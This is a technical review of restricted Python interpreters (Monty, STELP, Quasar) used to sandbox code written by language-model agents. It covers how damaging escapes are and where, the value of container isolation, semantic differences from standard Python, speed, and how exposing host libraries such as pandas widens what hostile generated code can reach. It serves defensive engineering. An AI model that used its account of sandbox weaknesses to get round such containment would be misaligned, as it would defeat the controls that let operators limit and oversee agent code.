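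When Monty ran inside the host's own process, that was a great deal. Prefect explained its contribution to the second prize with the remark that "a sandbox escape is a host compromise" when the interpreter is embedded. Where the interpreter runs therefore determines how much an escape is worth:

| Where the interpreter runs | What an attacker who takes it over can reach |
|---|---|
| Inside the host's process | The host's memory, access keys, files and network connections |
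| In a separate process on the same computer | Files and connections available to that user account |
| In a container or virtual machine | Whatever is inside, unless the attacker escapes from that as well |
| On another computer | That computer and anything it can connect to |

Pydantic has moved Monty down this table. Monty's Python and JavaScript packages now run local sessions in a separate process, except for the WebAssembly version, which uses a worker thread. An attacker who repeated the first winning attack in the separate process wouldn't find the host's secrets in environment variables, but could still open any file that the user account can read, including one that contains access keys.

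The commercial version adds operating-system isolation and the option of running Monty on another computer. Pydantic says running the code remotely limits the damage from an escape. The company has therefore accepted much of the case for a second layer of protection, at least for customers with more to lose, though it still argues that many agents don't need a full virtual machine.

The Python flaw in n8n shows how such a layer limits the damage when the language-level check fails. In one configuration, n8n ran the user's code next to the main application, and an attacker could take over the whole installation. In another, it ran the code in a separate container, so the same attack gave control of that container only.

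Both sides agree that a small subset of Python isn't enough for coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, which have to install packages, run compilers and start other programs. These agents rely on the operating system to limit which files and network addresses their commands can reach. Pydantic tells developers of such agents to use a container or virtual machine, and offers a way to run complete Python in a sandbox for work that needs outside packages. Hugging Face lets smolagents users run code in a container, and warns that no local Python interpreter can be completely secure.

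Operating-system isolation has also failed. In 2024, a flaw in runc, the program Docker uses to start containers, let code inside a container gain access to the host.

The better argument for layers is that the two kinds of restriction have different weaknesses. To exploit a flaw in a container, a program generally has to make unusual requests to the operating system or open particular files. A program in Monty can't do either while the interpreter works correctly. If the interpreter has a memory error, the attacker can make those requests but still needs a flaw in the container, so fixing either flaw would stop the attack.

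This protection is weaker if the layers share a mistake. In Monty's case, one piece of code depended on another being correct, although their two bugs looked separate. Similarly, a container adds little protection if the developer mounts the host's files inside it or gives it the host's access keys. A developer who moves Monty to another computer also has to check what is running there, because the same client can connect to a server that runs ordinary Python without language restrictions.

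The published vulnerabilities are a strong reason to add a second layer of protection around interpreters that share a process with the host's Python objects. Running Monty without a second layer is easier to justify, especially if the model reads only trusted data and the worker's user account can't access anything valuable. If strangers can influence the model through emails or web pages, the April 2026 escape is reason enough to run Monty in a container or on a separate computer, and to keep secrets somewhere else.

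## The functionality and speed that are lost

A container can run any Python program, including one that loads a large library or starts a compiler. A restricted language can't run some of those programs, and a few that it does run give different results. A script that looks up three orders and adds their prices loses almost nothing, but one that fits a statistical model to a million rows may fail as soon as it tries to import a library.

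### What Monty leaves out and why

Pydantic publishes a long list of the differences between Monty and standard Python. According to Pydantic's *Limitations*, Monty covers only the parts of Python that models need for their tasks, and "deliberately stops there". These are the main omissions:

| Missing | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party packages | `pandas`, `requests` | Monty lacks the binary interface of the standard interpreter |
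| Calls to native code | `ctypes` | Security |
| Network connections, other programs and threads | `socket`, `subprocess`, `multiprocessing`, `threading` | Security |
| Many other standard modules | `enum`, `operator` | Not built yet |
| Generator functions | `yield` | Not built yet |
| Metaclasses | `class A(metaclass=M)` | Not built yet |
| Much of reflection | `globals()`, `dir(x)`, a function's `__name__` | Pydantic gives no general reason |

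The biggest loss is third-party packages. Many popular ones, such as NumPy, contain compiled code that depends on the standard interpreter's internal data structures, which differ from Monty's. The podcast Talk Python reports that Monty will never install third-party packages, not even Pydantic's own library, because Pydantic would have to reproduce the whole interface that compiled code uses. Compiled packages would also weaken security, because their code runs directly on the processor, where Monty's limits don't apply.

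Monty is missing fewer modules than it used to. An earlier version of Pydantic's *Python subset* listed 13 modules that a program could import. The current documentation lists 32, two of which are the same module, and the additions include `random`, `time` and `hashlib`. Many modules are still incomplete. For example, Pydantic's *Standard library modules* notes that `functools` has only four of its functions. Monty's optional type checker can catch a missing function before the program runs, but it accepts `import enum`, which then fails at run time unless the host supplies that module.

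A generator function uses `yield` to produce values one at a time, for example to read search results page by page. A program can usually build a list instead, but the list takes more memory. A metaclass controls how Python creates other classes. Some large frameworks depend on metaclasses, but a script that calls a few tools rarely needs them.

Reflection lets a program examine its own parts. Without it, a program can't list an object's attributes or label a log entry with the name of the current function. Removing reflection also improves security. Pydantic's *Built-in functions* explains that Monty doesn't let a program read `[].__class__`. The escape that starts from an empty tuple therefore fails at its first step.

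Some smaller gaps are probably more of a nuisance, because models often use the missing features. Monty doesn't support `del`, `super()`, `@property` or exception classes defined by the program. Most of these have simple replacements. For example, a method can call its parent class by name instead of using `super()`.

Monty rejects unsupported syntax before any code runs, so the host can return the error to the model and safely ask for another version. But a missing function causes an error only when the program calls it. A program that calls `send_report` and then `dir(result)`, which is missing, would fail after sending the report.

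### Programs that run but behave differently

Suppose a program defines a class to record whether a customer has agreed to receive offers:

```python
class Consent:
    def __init__(self, given):
        self.given = given
    def __bool__(self):
        return self.given

if Consent(False):
    send_offer("ana@example.com")
```

Standard Python uses the method `__bool__` to decide whether an object counts as true, so the program doesn't send the offer. Monty ignores this method and treats every instance of a class that defines it as true, so the program sends the offer and finishes without an error.

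This line could do more damage:

```python
booked = any(book(flight) for flight in flights)
```

Suppose a program runs `any(book(f) for f in flights)`, where `book` is a host function that returns true if it books the flight. In standard Python, `any` takes one result at a time and stops at the first success, so the customer gets one flight. Monty currently turns the expression in brackets into a complete list first, according to Pydantic's *Python language / parser*, so the program would try to book every flight before `any` checked the results. Pydantic describes this difference as temporary.

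Other differences affect data. In the table, `x` is NaN ("not a number"), a value that often marks a gap in a dataset, and `customer` is an object from the host:

| Code | Standard Python | Monty |
|---|---|---|
| `[x].count(x)` | 1 | 0 |
| `x in [x]` | true | false |
| `re.sub(r"(\d+)", r"\2", "Room 12")` | an error | `"Room "` |
| `customer.email = "new@example.com"` | changes the customer's record | changes a copy |

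The third row contains a typo. The pattern has only one group, but the replacement refers to a second. Pydantic's *re module* explains that Monty replaces a missing group with nothing, so the room number disappears.

The last row shows a sensible protection, because a program shouldn't be able to change the host's records without permission. Pydantic's *Classes* says that the host gets its original object back, without the program's changes. But the program may still tell the customer that the new address has been saved. A developer who wants the program to update addresses has to provide a method for that.

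Pydantic documents all the differences it knows about, but it doesn't report how often these differences affect programs that models write. A developer could measure this by collecting some of an agent's programs, running them in both interpreters with fake host functions, and comparing the calls and the results. The developer could also add a description of the most dangerous differences to the model's prompt.

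RestrictedPython is less exposed to this problem because it uses Python's own compiler. STELP has its own function for each type of syntax node, so it could make similar mistakes. Shinde and colleagues checked for them by running 361 programs from a public dataset that lists each program's correct output, and all 361 gave the right output.

That is good evidence that STELP handles ordinary statements correctly. It doesn't show how much functionality STELP loses, because Shinde and colleagues selected only programs that fitted the configuration from their safety benchmark. That configuration excludes classes, `with` statements and the `json` and `datetime` modules, so programs that needed any of these couldn't count as failures. The paper doesn't report how many programs they left out.

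### How many tasks a model still completes

A better test gives the same tasks to a model with and without the restriction. Mell and colleagues did this for Quasar, using GPT-5, on 1,000 questions about images (GQA) and 93 assistant tasks (AgentDojo):

| How GPT-5 wrote the program | GQA: ran | GQA: correct | AgentDojo: ran | AgentDojo: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted Python | 99.6% | 71.8% | 76.3% | 64.5% |
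| Quasar's subset, described in the prompt | 97.9% | 71.4% | 82.8% | 63.4% |
| The same subset, with compiler errors returned to the model | 99.5% | 72.3% | 89.2% | 67.7% |

Restricting code to the subset sacrificed almost no functionality. The results differ by four questions in 1,000 on GQA and by one task on AgentDojo. More AgentDojo programs ran in Quasar than in Python. Mell and colleagues don't explain this, but perhaps the instructions led GPT-5 to write simpler programs.

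The last row shows that the compiler's errors are useful. It doesn't show that Quasar is more accurate than Python, because GPT-5 got another attempt only with Quasar. GPT-5 could also use Python's errors, but many of those appear only after a program has started to act.

On AgentDojo, both languages used CaMeL's method, in which the model plans without seeing the data. The comparison therefore isolates the language's effect, which is small. The large losses measured for CaMeL itself come mostly from the method.

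However, these programs are short. In the paper's example from GQA, a program of about eight lines finds the drinks in a picture and uses a vision model to check whether each one contains alcohol. It doesn't need classes or generators. The result can't be extended to a 500-line program that uses several libraries.

GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, had more trouble. Its programs ran for 92% of the GQA questions and answered 65% correctly. After training on 900 programs by GPT-5, it reached 99% and 71% on 100 questions outside the training set. The two gains are nearly equal, which suggests that the model mainly learned to stay within the subset, though it may also have learned better ways to answer the questions. Mell and colleagues don't give its score with unrestricted Python, so it's unclear how much accuracy a small model loses by using the subset. AgentDojo had too few tasks for this kind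 of training.

### What happens after a refusal

A strict subset loses less than its refusal rate suggests if most refused programs come back in an acceptable form. In STELP's repair test, Llama 3.3 70B fixed 90.2% of the flawed programs in under two retries, which gives some support for this. Shinde and colleagues attribute the slowest repairs to the model's limited ability, not to the feedback it received.

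But these programs were probably easy to repair, often by removing a line or two, because the same model had earlier added the flaws to working solutions. By contrast, an agent that needs a forbidden module has to find another way to do the job. The paper also doesn't say whether the repaired programs still solved their exercises, which could have been checked with HumanEval's tests.

Retries also take time, because each one needs two calls to a model. If each call took two seconds, ten retries would keep a customer waiting for 40 seconds.

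The medicine agent in *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* writes short programs to search databases. These programs can't contain `while` loops, classes, lambdas (small unnamed functions) or `with` statements, and they can import only `json`, `math`, `re` and `statistics`. The `statistics` module lets them calculate, for instance, the median of several laboratory measurements. The agent doesn't ask for a repair if a program breaks these rules.

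If a program breaks the rules, crashes or takes too long, the system discards it and sends the query to the database's ordinary search function. The search still returns records, but without the filtering or calculation the program would have added. The user might get an answer based on five measurements instead of their median. The system logs the failure but doesn't tell the user, so the user can't know that the answer may be less precise.

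The check rejected fewer than 1% of the programs, and fewer than 0.5% of the searches ran out of time. These figures don't include programs that passed the check and then crashed. Even so, they suggest that a very strict subset can work well for a narrow job. Searching a database seldom requires a class, and a program can sort records by year with a named function instead of a lambda.

This fallback is safe because repeating a search has no side effects. An agent that sends emails or makes payments has no equally harmless fallback when a program fails halfway through.

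### The time that restrictions add

To measure STELP's delay, Shinde and colleagues ran 262 programs 30 times each, both in STELP and with Python's own `exec()`. These are the increases in running time:

| Measure | Increase |
|---|---|
| Smallest | 0.05 ms |
| Median | 0.19 ms |
| Mean | 4.93 ms |
| Largest | 520 ms |

For a typical program, the delay is far too small for a user to notice. The mean is 26 times the median because a few programs slowed down much more than the rest. The paper doesn't identify them, but they probably contained long loops. STELP calls its own Python functions for every step of a loop, whereas the standard interpreter needs only a few instructions. In the paper's timings of individual statements, `while` loops had one of the largest increases, 0.11 ms, compared with 0.049 ms for an assignment.

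The slowest program would have exceeded the 200-millisecond limit in STELP's safety configuration, so the speed test presumably used a looser limit. Under the 200-millisecond limit, the slowdown would have caused a loss of functionality, because STELP would have stopped a correct program.

Pydantic, which makes Monty, emphasises its short start-up time. It reports that creating a new Monty session and running ten commands takes 1.2 ms, against 1,900 ms for a sandboxing service. Monty keeps processes ready and needs only one message in each direction for a command. Monty is faster partly because it runs on the host's computer, while the service runs elsewhere. The comparison is also of little use for judging long calculations, where the interpreter's speed matters more than the start-up time. But a saving of almost two seconds is substantial for a script that runs for a few milliseconds between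 tool calls.

Running Monty on another computer brings back some of the delay. Normally each host function pauses the program until the answer arrives, so a program that starts 20 calls together waits for 21 exchanges over the network. If each exchange takes 50 ms, the wait exceeds a second. Pydantic therefore lets the remote program send suitable calls without pausing, which reduces the wait to one exchange plus the slowest call. The host then has less control, because the program has moved on by the time the host receives a call and can't be stopped at that point.

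### The time that Quasar saves

A restricted language can also make programs faster. Quasar's variables never change, so its interpreter can determine which calls are independent and run them at the same time. In the program about drinks, it first has to find the drinks, but it can then send the questions about all of them at once. Python would wait for each answer before sending the next question.

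Mell and colleagues recorded how long each external call took in a program and what it returned. They then replayed these recordings in the Python and Quasar versions, so that random differences between calls wouldn't affect the comparison:

| Benchmark | Average reduction in running time | Tasks that became faster | Reduction for those tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | 18% | 49% | 37% |
| AgentDojo | 27% | 38% | 54% |
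| BrowseComp-Plus | 93% | not reported | not reported |

The AgentDojo figures aren't quite consistent. A 54% reduction in 38% of the tasks would lower the average by only about 21%, so one of the figures may be wrong.

On BrowseComp-Plus, where programs make many independent calls, a program that took 100 seconds in Python would take about seven in Quasar. A program that looks up an address and then sends one email would be no faster, because it needs the address before it can send the email.

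The measurements leave out the time GPT-5 needed to write the programs, so a user would notice a smaller improvement. The replay also assumes that a service answers 100 simultaneous requests as quickly as one, but many services limit how many requests a customer can make at once, which would reduce the gain. The averages include only programs that ran successfully in Quasar, not those the compiler refused.

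### Giving a program access to pandas

Suppose a model wants to compare average prices across regions. It would probably use pandas, the standard Python library for working with tables:

```python
import pandas as pd
sales = pd.read_csv("sales.csv")
print(sales.groupby("region")["price"].mean())
```

Monty has no pandas, so the program fails on the first line. The developer can let the host run pandas for the program, but the host's copy has all the host's permissions. For example, `read_csv` accepts a file path or a web address. If the host offers this function without checking its argument, the program gains access to the host's files and the network.

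To prevent the most careless exposure of host code, Pydantic's Monty does not accept a whole Python module as a host module, because that would also expose everything the module had imported. The developer has to select individual functions.

The developer could also load the table in the host and give the program the resulting object, a data frame. Monty lets the developer either list the methods the program may call or permit all the methods of the class. Permitting them all is risky because they include `to_csv` and `to_pickle`, which write files.

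Even then, the model's program wouldn't work as written. Python handles the square brackets in `table["price"]` through the method `__getitem__`, and Monty doesn't pass operations on such names to the host. The data frame's `groupby` method also returns a new object, and Pydantic notes that Monty doesn't wrap such results automatically. The developer would have to write that conversion, and the model would have to learn an unfamiliar version of pandas, which loses much of the advantage of using a language the model already knows.

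It is usually better to offer a function for the specific task, such as `average_price_by_region(year)`. The host can use pandas inside the function and return a few numbers. The Talk Python summary mentions "shims" of this kind for web requests and for DuckDB, a database that runs inside an application. These shims can still be too broad. DuckDB can read files named in a query, so a function that runs any query may also let the generated code read files.

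The more general the function, the more authority comes with it:

| What the host offers | What the program can do | What a hostile program might do |
|---|---|---|
| `average_price_by_region(year)` | Get one kind of summary | Learn the average prices |
| Selected methods of one data frame | Analyse that table | Read the whole table |
| All methods of a data frame | Nearly everything pandas can do with the table | Also write files with the host's permissions |
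| `read_csv` with any path | Load any table | Read the host's files and contact web addresses |

Quasar involves the same choice. Its external functions also run with the host's permissions, so a program that gains a library's functionality also gains its permissions.

Resource limits also become weaker. Suppose a program joins two tables of 100,000 rows each on a column that has the same value in every row. The result would have 10 billion rows. Monty's memory limit would stop the program if the join ran inside Monty, but it doesn't cover work in the host, so the host might run out of memory. The limit also doesn't count the wrapped objects that the host keeps until the session ends. A developer who offers a large library therefore has to add separate limits on time, memory and the size of results.

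### Which work fits

Subsets suit programs that call a few trusted tools and do simple work between the calls, such as filtering a list, choosing a branch or adding up a total. Willison reached a similar view from a short review of Monty by a coding agent. Pydantic's Samuel Colvin told Talk Python, before Monty had classes, that he was "amazed by how much LLMs just don't need classes". Pydantic doesn't give numbers, but its *Logfire sandboxes* says that Monty could run most of the cases that came up while the company was building a code-writing feature for agents, and that a few needed standard Python or a virtual machine.

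Safe subsets are mostly unsuitable for data science. Analysts try one method after another, so a developer can't easily predict which functions to offer, and the usual methods depend on compiled libraries. Monty can handle a small table with its `csv` and `statistics` modules, but the developer would have to watch for differences from standard Python, such as the treatment of NaN.

Software development fits even less well. A coding agent needs packages and other programs, and the code it writes will later run in standard Python. If Monty ran the tests, a function could pass in Monty and fail in standard Python, or the reverse.

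Programs that need packages like NumPy can run in Pydantic's sandboxed environment for standard Python, where they call host functions the same way as in Monty. A developer can use Monty for simple scripts and the full environment for everything else.

The host could choose automatically by trying each program in Monty first and sending it to the full environment if Monty rejected its syntax. Monty checks syntax before running anything, so the second attempt wouldn't repeat an email or a payment. But an attacker could then get a program to run in the full environment just by adding an unsupported statement such as `yield`. The developer would have to secure that environment against hostile programs and offer it only host functions that are safe for such programs to call.
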